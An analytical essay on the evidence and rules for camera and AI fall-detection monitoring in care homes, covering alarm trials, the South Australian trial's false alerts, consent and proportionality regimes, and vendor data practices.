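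The most rigorous tests of whether monitoring makes residents safer have used bed and chair alarms, which sound when a patient gets up. The trial protocol *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* summarises the earlier results. A 2018 Cochrane review pooled two hospital trials and found a relative risk of 0.93 for becoming a "faller", with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 2.24, so the alarms might have cut the risk by more than half or more than doubled it. In a later trial, the odds of falling were 1.54 times as high with alarms, but that difference could also have been due to chance. Considine, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Nurses’ experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care*, report that no randomised trial of alarms on their own has found a significant effect on falls or injuries.

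The Melbourne trial described in that protocol took the unusual approach of removing alarms. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* covered 18 hospital wards and 157,037 occupied bed days between April 2023 and January 2024. Researchers randomly assigned the wards either to use fewer alarms or to stop using them, and compared fall rates with those under the usual heavy use. Haines, Pu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bed Alarms for the Prevention of Falls in Hospitals* that this was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether cutting back on alarms made falls unacceptably more frequent. Stephen and colleagues, some of whom worked on the trial, summarise the result as showing that heavy use of alarms does not reduce hospital falls.

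These trials tested alarms in hospitals, where patients stay for days or weeks, so they don't show how much a camera could help Anna over several years. The evidence on newer devices is also weak. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review covering hospitals and long-term care, found nine studies that counted falls. Only one showed a significant benefit, an average of 1.6 fewer falls a month. The review concluded that the evidence does not confirm that detection systems reduce falls or the resulting injuries.

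Capstick and colleagues reached a similar view when they reviewed 29 earlier studies, reviews and reports before evaluating the lamps. Most found no significant reduction in falls, and those that did report one tended to lack a control group or describe their methods poorly. One exception was a 2025 meta-analysis that found significantly fewer falls with detection devices and alarms.

Their own result is probably the best recent evidence that monitoring prevents falls. After the lamps' alerts were turned on, falls dropped by about 32 percent, from 1.85 to roughly 1.28 per resident per month. The analysis compared the same residents before and after, and adjusted for differences between dates. The drop also has plausible explanations. The lamp lights the floor when someone gets out of bed at night and can warn staff that a high-risk resident is sitting on the edge of the bed. Staff also replayed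 falls to see what people had tripped over, then moved furniture.

The evaluation had no control group for falls, and the evaluators acknowledge that something else might have changed between the two stages. The lamps went mainly to high-risk residents in homes with many ambulance call-outs. A resident who got a lamp after a particularly bad month would probably have fallen less often in the following months anyway.

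Changes in recorded falls are also hard to interpret when the device being evaluated detects falls. An earlier evaluation of the same lamp in Suffolk found that recorded falls went up, and attributed the increase to the lamp detecting falls that staff would have missed. That may be right, but if an increase is taken as better detection and a decrease as prevention, no result could count against the product. The Lancashire evaluation largely avoids this problem because the lamps counted the falls in both stages.

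SafelyYou's first pilot is much weaker evidence. In *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review*, Bayen, Jacquemot and colleagues (2017) filmed 16 falls in one facility over three months and saw fewer in the last month. With so few falls, one resident moving out or getting new slippers could produce the same drop.

The review of 35 studies by Stephen and colleagues can't settle whether monitoring makes residents safer, because it covered how people use and view video monitoring and did not assess the studies' risk of bias. It describes an earlier review of hospitals that replaced bedside observers with staff watching screens. Falls did not increase, and in some cases they decreased, but none of the studies was a randomised trial. NHS England commissioned a review of mental health wards, and its findings were no more encouraging.

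Some devices may make it harder for residents to move around. Dementia Australia's *Review into technology and closed-circuit television in aged care* (2022) points out that a black sensor mat can look like a hole in the floor to someone with dementia. If Anna saw one beside her bed, she might be afraid to get up.

### The South Australian trial

SA Health, South Australia's health department, tested cameras and microphones with automated alerts at two of its own sites from March 2021 to March 2022. The sites were Northgate House, a residential mental health service, and the aged-care service at Mount Pleasant District Hospital. The trial followed revelations of abuse and neglect in aged care, some from cameras relatives had hidden, according to ABC News' *Aged care CCTV trial using artificial intelligence* (2022).

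InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* reports that 41 of the 57 residents, or their guardians, agreed to have the bedroom devices switched on. The other 16 avoided monitoring only in their own rooms, because devices also ran in the common areas.

The software looked for falls, screams, calls for help and movements suggesting that someone needed assistance. When it detected one, it sent a text to an off-site monitoring centre, which contacted the care staff. As Alalouff explains in a report for the security industry, the operators could not look at the footage, so nobody could filter out an obvious mistake before an aide had to stop what she was doing.

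The system had problems from the start. In March 2021 the state's health minister told parliament that somebody flicking a bin had triggered the sensors, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2021). The technicians took four months to calibrate the system, making the microphones less sensitive, adding cameras to cover blind spots and adjusting the software to distinguish a person from a coat on a chair.

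In October 2021, South Australia's aged care AI trial added an alert for a "sit fall", in which someone sinks to the floor. Carers often drop to one knee to help a resident, and the software classified this as a fall, so false alerts surged. SA Health had expected up to ten a day, but the average was about three times that, according to iTnews' *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*.

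Over the year, the system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody verified as true events. Newspapers and the minister called them all false. Most surely were, but a few may have been real, because by the final months staff could no longer answer every alert. At least once, they did not respond to an alert for a resident who had fallen. Crikey (2022) reports that staff paused the alerts 18 times, and that 70 percent of staff said the system had not improved their ability to respond to safety events.

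Alalouff reports that the system detected 22 percent of actual events between January and March 2022, up from less than 2 percent between July and December 2021. InnovationAus uses similar wording. Taken literally, this means the system missed almost four in five real events even at its best. That is hard to reconcile with Crikey's statement that the system accurately detected real falls and calls for help.

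The 22 percent could conceivably instead be the share of alerts that were real. At the trial's average of 33 false alerts a day, that would mean about nine real events a day among 57 residents. That is far too many to all be falls, but it might be possible if the count included every call for help. The wording in both reports favours the other reading, but neither explains how anyone counted the events the system missed.

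SA Health had hired the consultancy PwC to evaluate the trial. PwC found no evidence that the system had improved or worsened the quality or safety of care. It did not assess the technology's capability, and it thought the trial might have allowed too little time to adapt the software to a care home. Residents were mostly untroubled by the false alerts, and some liked the extra attention.

The false alerts led staff to stop answering alerts, including one for a real fall. A federal health department spokeswoman told ABC News that the false alerts had not put anyone in danger, which is difficult to accept. The trial cost A$839,564 against a budget of A$785,000, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022). SA Health left the equipment in place but stopped using it.

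The false alerts also affected the privacy of people the system was not meant to protect. For each alert, the system saved the 90 seconds before the event and the five minutes after. If each produced a separate clip, 12,000 alerts would generate 1,300 hours of footage, much of it showing carers kneeling. The system kept recordings for 60 days and then moved them to an archive for seven years. A less accurate monitor can therefore store far more footage of someone like Carl.

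### Why most alerts are false

Falls are rare compared with all the other movements in a room, so even quite accurate software can produce mostly false alerts.

The South Australian trial had about 12,000 false alerts in a year, or 33 a day. Suppose that one resident fell every four days across the two sites and that the software detected a generous 90 percent of those falls. It would then have detected about 82 falls in the year, and an aide who answered every alert would have found a fallen resident about once in 147 times.

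The result doesn't depend much on the assumed number of falls. In their 2017 pilot, Bayen and colleagues cite an average of about four falls a year for each nursing-home resident with dementia. Even if all 57 residents fell that often, less than 2 percent of the alerts would be real.

Catching every fall would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real either, since it would add only nine real alerts to the original 82. Cutting false alerts by 90 percent would help far more, making about 6 percent of alerts real. For half of all alerts to be real, the two sites together could have only one false alert every four or five days.

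Fall detection can look much more reliable in tests than in everyday use because falls often make up a large share of the test clips. In *The Validity of Video Fall Detection for Assisted Living Residents with Dementia* (Jones, Davis and colleagues, 2025), four trained researchers watched 100 clips of residents on the ground, half of which showed falls. They recognised 41 of the 50 falls and wrongly identified three of the other clips as falls, so 93 percent of the clips they flagged showed falls. If a monitor made errors at the same rates on 1,000 clips, of which only ten showed falls, it would flag about eight falls and 59 other events, and only 12 percent of its alerts would be correct.

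The researchers, some of whom worked for SafelyYou, had the most trouble deciding whether someone had fallen when the person slid slowly from a bed to the floor. If trained people can't always tell from a recording, software will struggle too.

When most alerts are false, staff learn to answer them slowly or ignore them, which researchers call alert fatigue. Each aide has good reason to do this. If an aide is helping one resident on the toilet and gets an alert that another has fallen, leaving the first could cause a real fall, while the alert is almost certainly false. But an aide who stays every time will eventually leave a fallen resident on the floor.

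Giving monitors only to people who fall often would raise the share of alerts that are real. Residents in the Lancashire evaluation still fell about 1.28 times a month each after the alerts came on. If 57 people fell that often over a year and the software caught 90 percent of their falls, about 6 percent of the alerts would be real, even with 12,000 false ones. Apart from privacy, this is a good practical reason not to put monitors in every room. Dementia Australia opposes blanket surveillance, though it accepts that monitoring may suit some residents.

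The same problem can arise with a single family's device. Suppose Anna falls four times a year and her monitor sends her daughter one false alert a day, perhaps when Carl kneels to put on her slippers. Even if the monitor catches every fall, about 99 percent of the alerts will be false. Each time, the daughter will either look at a clip of Carl or ring the home and ask someone to check, which at night means an aide walking into a room where Bea is trying to sleep.

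### Whether newer systems raise fewer false alerts

The South Australian software dates from 2021, and programs that interpret images have improved greatly since then. A current system should be much better at telling a kneeling carer from a fallen resident. The trial shows what can happen when a home installs a poor detector, but later products won't necessarily perform as badly.

There is some evidence that monitors have become more accurate. In July 2023 the NHS board in Lancashire and South Cumbria installed low-cost radar sensors, and care homes complained of false fall alerts and alarm fatigue. The board then looked for something more accurate and chose the Nobi lamps. Most staff found the lamps easy to use and managers wanted more of them, which suggests a lower rate of false alerts than in South Australia.

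Capstick and colleagues also repeat a reported figure of 100 percent accuracy, with no missed falls, at British pilot sites. A system can catch every fall and still produce many false alerts, so a buyer also needs to know the false-alert rate. There doesn't seem to be an independent count of the lamps' false alerts per room.

SafelyYou's cameras have the same problem. In the 2021 study, a person counted as being on the floor if any part of the body other than the feet touched it, including a knee. The software looked for anyone on the floor, which helps it detect a fall when several people are in the room. But Carl could also count when he kneels beside Anna's bed, unless something else filters him out.

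Newer systems have probably reduced false alerts, but nobody seems to have published a trial showing by how much. A care home could find out fairly cheaply by running a monitor in a few rooms for a month, with the consent of residents and their roommates, and asking staff to note what they found after each alert. It should also compare the alerts with the falls that staff discovered themselves, to identify any the monitor missed.

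### When footage exposes abuse

Cameras have exposed mistreatment in several well-documented cases, including Jackie Hourigan's. An aide who has hurt someone has strong reasons not to report it, and a resident with dementia may be unable to, so a recording may be the only evidence.

Footage can protect residents only if someone watches it. During SafelyYou's 2017 pilot, managers could view the previous 72 hours of footage on a mobile device but hardly ever did for the first seven weeks. Then a camera recorded a resident who fell during the day and lay on the floor for almost three hours without help. The researchers reported this to the managers, who became much more interested in the videos. Similar neglect could have been recorded in the earlier weeks without anyone noticing.

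Software could search the footage, but it finds only what its makers designed it to find. The South Australian trial was partly a response to abuse, yet none of its four alert categories was abuse itself. A scream might reveal an assault, but an aide who ignored a resident's call bell or left her in wet clothes would not have set off an alert, which was what prompted the system to save a clip.

Footage can also seem to show abuse that did not happen, as the clips of Jannet Smykalski did in Edmonton. A low-quality picture from one angle can make an accident look like abuse, so it is safer to treat a clip as a reason to investigate than as proof.

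Nobody knows how often cameras find abuse. The cases that reach a court or a newspaper are the ones in which a family found something, and relatives who watched for a year and saw only ordinary care have nothing to report. Anna's daughter therefore can't use these cases to estimate how likely her monitor is to reveal anything. They do suggest that it could be valuable if she already has a specific reason for concern, such as unexplained bruises.

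### Whether cameras deter abuse

Footage of abuse can't show that cameras prevent it, although people often draw that conclusion from these cases. The conclusion seems natural because most people behave better when they think someone is watching. But if the camera was hidden, as Hourigan's was, it could not have deterred the aide, because she didn't know about it. If the aide did know about it and was cruel anyway, it failed to deter her on that occasion. When a camera does deter someone, there is no abuse to record.

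Dementia Australia found insufficient evidence that surveillance alone reduces abuse, neglect or accidental injuries. It cites a paper on video surveillance in psychiatric units, which reported that cameras made residents and staff feel more secure without making them objectively safer. Psychiatric units differ from Anna's nursing home in many ways, including who is likely to hurt whom, so this is only indirect evidence. Still, it is a reason not to judge a monitor by how reassured people feel.

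The South Australian trial did not find an effect on safety, but it had only 57 residents, so it provides almost no evidence about whether cameras deter abuse. Abuse is hard to study because it is relatively rare and people hide it. Suppose that 5 percent of residents suffer abuse in a year and that cameras cut this to 3.5 percent, which would be a very worthwhile improvement. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 2,800 residents with cameras and 2,800 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. It would need more if whole homes were assigned together, since residents of the same home share the same staff.

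Counting reported abuse can also give the wrong answer, because cameras help people discover it. For example, a home might have ten incidents a year, of which staff or relatives report two. After it installs cameras, there might be six incidents, of which they report five. Abuse would have fallen by 40 percent, but reports would have more than doubled, so the cameras would appear to have increased abuse.

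Some indirect evidence suggests that staff behave differently when someone may review what they do. In the 2021 SafelyYou study, residents waited much less time for help once staff began receiving the weekly footage, before they received any immediate alerts. The footage may have deterred staff from leaving someone on the floor, or managers may have organised the night shift better.

Monitoring can also put residents at risk. If aides avoid a monitored room, as they did Mary Ann Papp's, a resident may be less likely to be handled roughly but more likely to fall going to the toilet alone. An aide who wants to hurt someone might also do it in the bathroom, or choose a resident without a camera, in which case Anna's monitor would protect her partly by shifting the harm to someone else. There seem to be no good data on how often this happens.

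A convincing study would randomly assign many homes to have visible cameras or not, and measure harm in a way that doesn't depend on the footage. Nurses from outside the homes could examine residents in both groups for unexplained injuries without knowing which homes had cameras. They should also examine residents without cameras in the monitored homes, to find out whether the abuse had stopped or moved to another room.

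## Rules for monitoring when not everyone has agreed

Suppose Anna's daughter decides to ask everyone. In a typical month, Bea, twelve aides and nurses, a cleaner, a physiotherapist and five visitors might come into the room. If each of the twenty is 95 percent likely to say yes, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is about 36 percent. If each is 90 percent likely, the chance falls to about 12 percent. The daughter would also have to ask again whenever the home brought in an agency aide.

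A rule that requires everyone's agreement therefore lets almost anyone block the monitor. It also pressures people to sign. If eleven staff members agree and Carl refuses, the daughter may wonder what he has to hide, and an aide who expects that reaction will probably sign regardless of what he thinks of cameras.

One person's agreement can also expose other people. If Bea agrees to audio recording, the microphone picks up Dina too. When they talk about Bea's son and his drinking, it records information about him, though he may never have been in the room. No one could have asked for his consent beforehand because they didn't know he would come up.

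Levy and colleagues describe privacy as interdependent, meaning that a decision about one person's privacy affects the privacy of others. Consent works best when the person who signs also bears the consequences, as with a hip operation. In a two-bed room, consenting to one resident's monitoring also gives up some of the other resident's privacy.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can be used to judge a monitor without starting from signed consent. Under this theory, a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. If Carl tells the night aide that Anna was unsteady at breakfast, nobody thinks he needs Anna's written permission. Passing the same fact to a company that wants to sell her a walking frame breaks the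 norms of a care home, even if she once ticked a consent box.

The theory is less helpful where norms are unsettled, as they are for a device that writes an evening summary. Existing norms can also be bad. In some homes, staff may expect one another to keep quiet about rough handling, and residents benefit when a camera reveals it. Nissenbaum allows for this by asking whether a new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. But people who agree that a care home exists to look after its residents still disagree about how much recording that justifies and who should decide.

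### Four rival rules

Under a rule of unanimous consent, nobody may record a person in a care setting unless she agrees. Anna's safety is a good reason for Anna to give up some privacy, but it isn't obviously a reason for Dina to, and Dina knows better than anyone what she loses by being recorded. States with all-party consent laws already apply a version of this rule to private conversations. Few organisations seem to defend it for every kind of recording. The British charity Age UK (2018) comes fairly close, saying that care homes should use cameras only with the informed consent of residents or their representatives. Its statement doesn't extend this condition to staff or visitors.

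A second rule leaves the decision to the resident, because the room is her home. Elder Voice Advocates, a group that Jackie Hourigan's daughter helped found, lobbied for a law of this kind. A person who lives in her own house can put a camera in the kitchen without asking the plumber, and it is hard to see why she should lose that freedom when she becomes frail. A thought experiment by John Chesterman, an Australian public advocate, also supports this rule. *A Review of the International Evidence of the Effectiveness of the Use* (Davidson, McCartan and Best, 2020) retells it: the health department proposes to put cameras in your living room, kitchen, bathroom and bedroom to keep you safe. Most people would object, presumably in part because someone else was deciding for them.

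The resident's choice is a weaker argument for monitoring in a shared room, which is why most laws of this kind give the roommate a veto. Levy and colleagues point out that these laws also protect only residents whose relatives have the time, money and skill to install a camera and watch the footage. According to KFF Health News, New Jersey and Wisconsin lend cameras to worried families, which removes the cost but doesn't provide anyone to watch the footage.

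American provider associations have resisted giving residents this right. LeadingAge opposed Arizona's 2025 camera bill, as did the local affiliate of the American Health Care Association, whose members are mostly for-profit providers. The national association takes no position on cameras. The bill's sponsor, Quang Nguyen, said that people who voted against it should be told they don't care about the elderly. That is unfair to LeadingAge, which has a legitimate worry about confidential visits. But defeating a bill doesn't protect those visits, because each home then makes its own policy. Several relatives told KFF Health News that administrators said cameras weren't permitted but never raised the subject again, and the cameras stayed in place.

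A third approach is to give notice and then limit what anyone may do with the recordings. The main reason to do this is that most of the harm from a recording comes later, when somebody shares it, searches it or keeps it for years. Limits on use protect people whom nobody could have asked, including Bea's son, and they still apply when the staff change. Quebec's government relies heavily on this approach, although it also requires roommates' consent. Its 2024 leaflet lists the interests that its regulation takes into account: residents' privacy, families' need to watch over their relatives, and the reputation and working relationships of staff. But this approach gives Carl no say, and he has to trust the installer to obey the limits when nobody is checking.

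The last rule forbids monitoring unless someone can show a need for it. Carl, Dina and Bea have unequal power to refuse, but a requirement to give reasons protects all three equally. *La Cnil autorise la vidéosurveillance en cas de suspicion de mauvais traitements*, in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, describes a strict version that the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, adopted in 2024. A French care home may put a camera in a resident's room only if there is a substantiated suspicion of mistreatment, based, for example, on a bruise or a change in behaviour, and an internal inquiry has failed to settle it. The camera may run only for a limited time. Staff must switch it off when relatives visit, unless the relatives are the suspects, and the home must tell employees in advance that it may use such cameras. If a family asks for a camera, only the home can install it.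 The president of Synerpa, which represents private care homes in France, welcomed the recommendation, so providers don't object to every rule on cameras, though this one leaves them in control.

If monitoring requires a demonstrated need, a family may have to prove mistreatment to get the camera that would prove it. Some British cases suggest that this problem is smaller than it looks. Davidson and colleagues note that staff or relatives first raised concerns at Winterbourne View, Dunmurry Manor and Muckamore Abbey, three institutions where cameras helped to record worrying behaviour by staff. Jackie Hourigan's children also had suspicions before they had footage. At Muckamore, however, the recordings then revealed further problems that nobody had reported, and a strict threshold could leave such problems hidden.

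### Critics who would rather fix the care

Clara Berridge thinks the argument over cameras distracts from the care itself. She told KFF Health News that cameras are "a symptom, not a solution", and that surveillance can mean treating staff as suspects. The Conseil pour la protection des malades (2017), a Quebec patients' group, opposed the province's draft regulation on similar grounds. It said that in every known case where a family had installed a camera in desperation, managers had grossly neglected the family's complaints. It wanted homes to hire competent staff and answer complaints promptly, and it feared that some relatives would watch the camera instead of visiting. Ireland's National Disability Authority advised in 2015 against using cameras in residential disability centres to detect or deter abuse. It said that people with disabilities feel safe when staff treat them with dignity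 and respect.

This is good advice for a government with money to spend on care, but much less useful to a daughter who found bruises this afternoon. The Conseil said it understood very well why families had acted as they did. Any rule should still address one concern in the criticism by preventing homes from using monitors to get by with fewer staff. NHS England tells mental health hospitals never to treat digital technology as a "solution" to low staffing in a way that reduces the time staff spend with patients.

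### Safeguards that work without consent

Levy and colleagues sorted the safeguards in seven states' laws into seven kinds.

| Kind of safeguard | Examples |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic | Consent forms, bans on retaliation, penalties for homes that break the rules |
| Technological | Encryption, a ban on still photographs, limits on focus or volume |
| Visual | Door signs, cameras in plain view |
| Spatial | Fixed cameras, cameras that point away from a roommate, room moves |
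| Temporal | Set hours, an agreed duration, regular reviews |
| Situational | A threat to the resident before monitoring starts, privacy during visits |
| Litigation | Conditions for using footage in court, limits on liability, duties to report abuse |

A time limit and several of the other safeguards protect Dina whether or not anyone asks for her consent, which matters because nobody gives her a consent form.

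Washington State has the best-known rule limiting monitoring to certain situations. A nursing-home resident must identify a threat to her health, safety or property before monitoring begins. Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Electronic monitoring equipment* (2008), she and the home must also agree in writing on how long the monitoring will last, and she must sign and date each quarterly review of whether she still needs it.

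Almost any family could meet the threat requirement, because a risk of falling is a threat to health and nobody has to verify it. The requirement is still useful because it gives reviewers a written concern to judge the monitor against. Once Anna's daughter has written "bruises on the upper arms, cause unknown", keeping the device for another two years is harder to justify after an aide has left and the bruises have stopped. The home is a poor choice of reviewer because the threat may be one of its own employees.

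Even Washington doesn't require a threat everywhere. According to the Washington Administrative Code, an earlier version of the state's rule for adult family homes, which are private houses licensed to look after a few residents, also required one. The code's current text, *Electronic monitoring equipment*, took effect in August 2021 and leaves out that requirement. Homes must still review the monitor's "use" every quarter, but not the need for it, so a review could consist of noting that the camera works.

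Quebec's *Règlement concernant les modalités d'utilisation de mécanismes de surveillance par un usager* (Éditeur officiel du Québec, 2018) allows a resident or representative to install a monitor only to protect the resident or her belongings, or to check the quality of her care. They may record only if those purposes require it. A representative may monitor continuously only if the purpose justifies it, so Anna's daughter would need a reason to leave the device on all day. Worry about falls at night would not obviously justify running it on Sunday afternoon while Dina is there.

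Every six months, the resident or representative must ask whether the original reasons for monitoring still hold, whether the monitor has achieved its aim and whether they have followed the rules. They must ask similar questions about any recordings they have kept. They answer these questions themselves and don't have to show anyone the answers. The regulation sets no penalty of its own. A home must appoint someone to help families comply, and giving that person a copy of each review would be a simple improvement.

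In New Mexico, a resident may restrict when a device operates, how sharply it focuses and how loudly it picks up sound. Washington's assisted-living rule, also in the Washington Administrative Code's *Electronic monitoring equipment*, requires the resident's service agreement to name each person or organisation with access to the monitoring. In Anna's case, the agreement would have to name the manufacturer if its employees can open clips, and perhaps a contractor that labels them.

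Texas and Louisiana add a duty to report abuse. Texas presumes that a relative has viewed each recording within 14 days, and anyone who receives a recording from that relative must report any abuse it shows within seven days. A person who sends the state several recordings must point out where the abuse appears. In Louisiana, anyone who views an incident that a reasonable person would consider abuse or neglect must report it to the nursing home.

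These duties give the people recorded without their consent some protection in return. If footage showed an aide hitting Anna, her daughter might move her to another home and keep the clip for a lawsuit, leaving Bea with the same aide. A duty to report makes that harder. Texas's version is better because the report goes to the state, while in Louisiana it could go to the home responsible, which might do nothing.

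### Proportionality, step by step

Proportionality is a four-step test. An intrusion must serve a legitimate aim, be effective, be the least intrusive means available, and do no more harm than good. *Human rights and the use of cameras and other recording equipment* (2021), a guide from the British Institute of Human Rights, also starts with the question of whether any law permits the intrusion. The guide explains what public bodies must do under the UK's Human Rights Act, which wouldn't bind Anna's daughter. But she could still use the test to decide what to do, and a legislature could require her to.

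Suppose first that the daughter suspects a particular aide. Anna has had finger-shaped bruises on her arms after three weekends in a row, and she becomes frightened at bedtime. The same aide, who isn't Carl, worked on each of those nights. The daughter complained, and the home investigated and found nothing.

Protecting Anna from assault is plainly a legitimate aim. A camera is likely to show what happens, provided somebody watches the footage promptly. It is much less certain that the camera would deter the aide.

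The third step takes more thought. The home could send two aides to Anna at night, or move the suspected aide to another corridor. Either would be less intrusive than a camera, and the home should do one at once. But moving the aide might only shift the harm to another resident, and neither measure would show whether the aide is guilty. If the daughter needs a camera to find out, it doesn't have to run all week. Recording only on weekend nights would leave out Carl, who works weekday mornings, and Dina, who visits in the daytime. The daughter could extend the hours if new bruises appeared during the week.

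The remaining concern is the privacy of Bea, who would be on camera while she slept, and of innocent staff on the weekend shift. Pointing a camera at Anna's bed for four weekends, with approval from someone outside the family, seems justified by the good chance of stopping an assault. Doing so for a year would be much harder to defend.

An English court reached a similar answer in a case that BIHR describes. Peter, a man with cerebral palsy and a severe learning disability, had round-the-clock carers in his own home. His family suspected one of them of abuse, but an investigation was inconclusive because he couldn't communicate what had happened. A judge in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults who lack capacity, allowed CCTV in his home but stressed that it would not be justified in many other cases. Peter lived alone, so the court didn't have to consider anybody in Bea's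 position.

Now suppose there are no bruises and no suspect. Anna fell once last year, and her daughter worries about it. BIHR thinks it would be very difficult to justify restricting someone's privacy purely to give their family peace of mind. That seems right, but the daughter could fairly say that she wants to get help to Anna quickly, which is a legitimate aim. The monitor may also achieve it, since there is fairly good evidence that monitors bring faster help when someone close by answers the alerts. It is less likely to do so if the alerts go to a phone several hours away.

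The full monitor fails at the third step. BIHR suggests call bells, pendants, staff visits and movement sensors that don't record. The CNIL considers cameras for fall safety disproportionate in principle, because they film residents constantly where they live and may put staff under continuous surveillance, while floor sensors and infrared detectors can detect falls instead. The CNIL's position may be too strict for some people. A mat beside the bed won't detect a fall by the window, and a resident who falls every week might reasonably want a camera that helps staff see whether she hit her head, though Anna has fallen only once.

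It helps to assess each function separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole product. An alert when Anna is on the floor at night is fairly easy to justify, particularly if the device discards its images. The microphone adds little to that alert. The evening summary and the stored clips add almost nothing to her safety, and they account for most of the intrusion on Bea, Carl and Dina's privacy.

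Monitoring must also be justified by a need of the person being monitored. BIHR describes Oliver, an autistic man with a learning disability who sometimes harmed himself and lived in supported accommodation with three other people. Staff put a camera in his bedroom because having someone sit with him all day would have distressed him more, and a judge had to check the decision. They then put cameras in the other three bedrooms but left them off. The provider had to remove those cameras because staff had shown a need only for Oliver, and installing the others "just in case" was not justified.

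### Where the rules disagree

The four rules give different answers in the two versions of Anna's case.

| Rule | Suspected abuser on the staff | No suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous consent | No monitor if the suspect refuses | No monitor unless all staff, visitors and roommates agree |
| Resident's choice | Monitor, if Anna wants it | Monitor, if Anna wants it |
| Notice and limits | Monitor, with a sign and restricted use | Monitor, with a sign and restricted use |
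| Shown need | Monitor, for a limited time | Fall sensor at most |

Requiring unanimous consent works worst when the stakes are highest, because the person a daughter suspects can refuse to be recorded. The rule could exempt suspects, but someone would then have to decide who counts as one, which means judging whether monitoring is needed. Requiring everyone's agreement is still quite reasonable for private conversations, or for a camera installed only for company.

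When there is a suspect, the other three rules allow a monitor but differ on the sign. A notice on Anna's door warns the aide, who may behave well until the camera is gone. This helps Anna while it lasts, but it prevents her daughter from finding out the truth. The CNIL's general warning to all employees is a sensible compromise because everyone knows the home may use cameras, but the aide doesn't know there is one in Anna's room tonight.

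The rules differ most when nobody suspects anything. If Anna understands the monitor and wants it, the resident's choice rule lets her have it without giving reasons, while the shown-need rule allows her only a mat. That restriction seems overbearing in a private room where a camera would record only staff and the occasional visitor, but much fairer when Bea is six feet away. Whether it is fair therefore depends a good deal on how many other people the device records and how often, and none of the four rules accounts for this directly.

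Requiring a need also means deciding who judges it. In France, the home makes the final decision on a family's request, which is hard to accept when the family suspects the home's staff. An ombudsman or a court would be more independent but slower. An outside body could also act for residents with no relatives, who don't benefit from a rule that relies on families to buy cameras.

### What AI monitors need under each rule

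An AI monitor interprets what it records, unlike a plain camera, so somebody has to check how often it is wrong. Under rules that require unanimous consent or leave the choice to the resident, the people deciding need to know the error rates before they agree. Under rules that require notice and limits, the rates matter because false alerts may create extra clips of bystanders. They matter most if the installer has to show a need for the monitor, since a detector that misses most falls can't meet that need.

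NHS England's 2025 principles for mental health wards are among the clearest official guidance on this. Under these principles, a hospital must examine the evidence for the type of ward where it plans to use a technology. If good evidence is scarce, it should run a trial with an independent evaluation before wider use. It must then keep measuring whether patients benefit, and repeat the assessment if it moves the technology to a different setting. NSUN has criticised the principles for not obliging trusts to comply. They also don't help Anna's daughter, because she can't run a trial in one bedroom. For consumer products, a regulator would have to make manufacturers publish independent figures for missed events and for false alerts per room per month.

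NHS England says that hospitals should not use personal data from these technologies for anything except the care of the patient concerned, unless the patient consents or there is another lawful basis, such as a court order. A nursing home that followed this would find it hard to use Anna's alerts to rank Carl against other aides. Quebec's regulation limits the use and sharing of any copy, "transcription" or partial reproduction of a recording. This arguably includes a written summary of a day's footage, which the drafters may not have expected. Anyone who shares such material must usually protect the identity of the people in it, so if summaries count, the daughter couldn't freely forward one that named Carl.

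Washington's camera rules have a gap. Homes may use motion alerts, floor sensors and similar devices as part of a resident's care plan without following those rules, if the devices don't transmit or record a "human-viewable image, sound or resident name". This exemption is sensible for a pressure mat, but it may also cover software that watches the room all day and sends only text, even if its log entries identify Dina by the bed and time of her visits. A stick figure is probably a human-viewable image, so software that shows Dina as one could fall under the camera rules even if the image reveals less about her than the log would.

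A third party can't contest or delete a record unless she knows it exists. Teton, a Danish company that makes AI monitors for care homes and hospitals, shows how this can work and where it falls short. Teton says its device normally processes images inside the room and deletes them immediately. It recommends that homes give residents an opt-out form. The company asks separately for consent to a training mode, which, according to Teton's *What is Consent?*, may record up to twenty 30-second clips a day and upload them for labelling. The triggers include a person on the floor and situations the software can't recognise. An aide kneeling to fasten a shoe, or a visitor playing on the carpet with a grandchild, could well trigger a recording.

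In a January 2024 privacy notice attached to its Danish consent form, the *Samtykkeerklæring*, Teton acknowledges that these clips may show staff and relatives who haven't agreed. It relies on the resident's consent and its own "legitimate interest", a ground in European law that doesn't require the recorded person's agreement. The contract is an example of interdependent privacy, because Anna's signature helps to justify recording Dina. Teton says it doesn't try to identify anyone, and it lets people object or request access or deletion. It may keep clips for up to ten years.

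Unlike most American visitors, Dina could use these rights if she knew about them. The clips carry a date, a location code and a camera number but no names, so she would have to say when she visited and which room she was in. But the notice comes with the resident's form, so a Sunday visitor may not see it. A line on the door sign with the company's contact details would fix that. Carl needs more, because he could lose his job over a wrong entry such as "aide pushes resident". He should be able to see an entry about him and have the footage preserved while he disputes it.

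Denmark's data protection authority plans to examine AI in health and care settings in 2026, particularly where vulnerable people have little chance to opt out, according to GRC Report's *Denmark’s Data Protection Authority Draws a Hard Line on AI*. Arizona's 2026 disclosure statute will let families learn which homes track people in residents' rooms, but it gives nobody a way to correct or delete what the software wrote.

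A monitor may also miss a fall. Levy and colleagues describe rules that limit homes' liability for privacy breaches, but no rule on who must respond to an alert. If Anna lies on the floor until morning, the manufacturer may say it never promised to catch every fall, the home may say the alerts went to her daughter, and the daughter may say she was asleep. This confusion is most likely under the resident's choice, because a family can install a device without any agreement with the home about alerts. Under the other rules, the home may be just as unprepared unless someone has decided in advance who will respond.

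A one-page agreement could settle most of it by setting out who answers alerts at each hour, how quickly they must go to the room and what happens when the internet fails. It should also commit staff to their usual night checks. Otherwise an aide may skip Anna's room because she has a monitor, and a missed alert would then leave her worse off than if her daughter had never bought the device.
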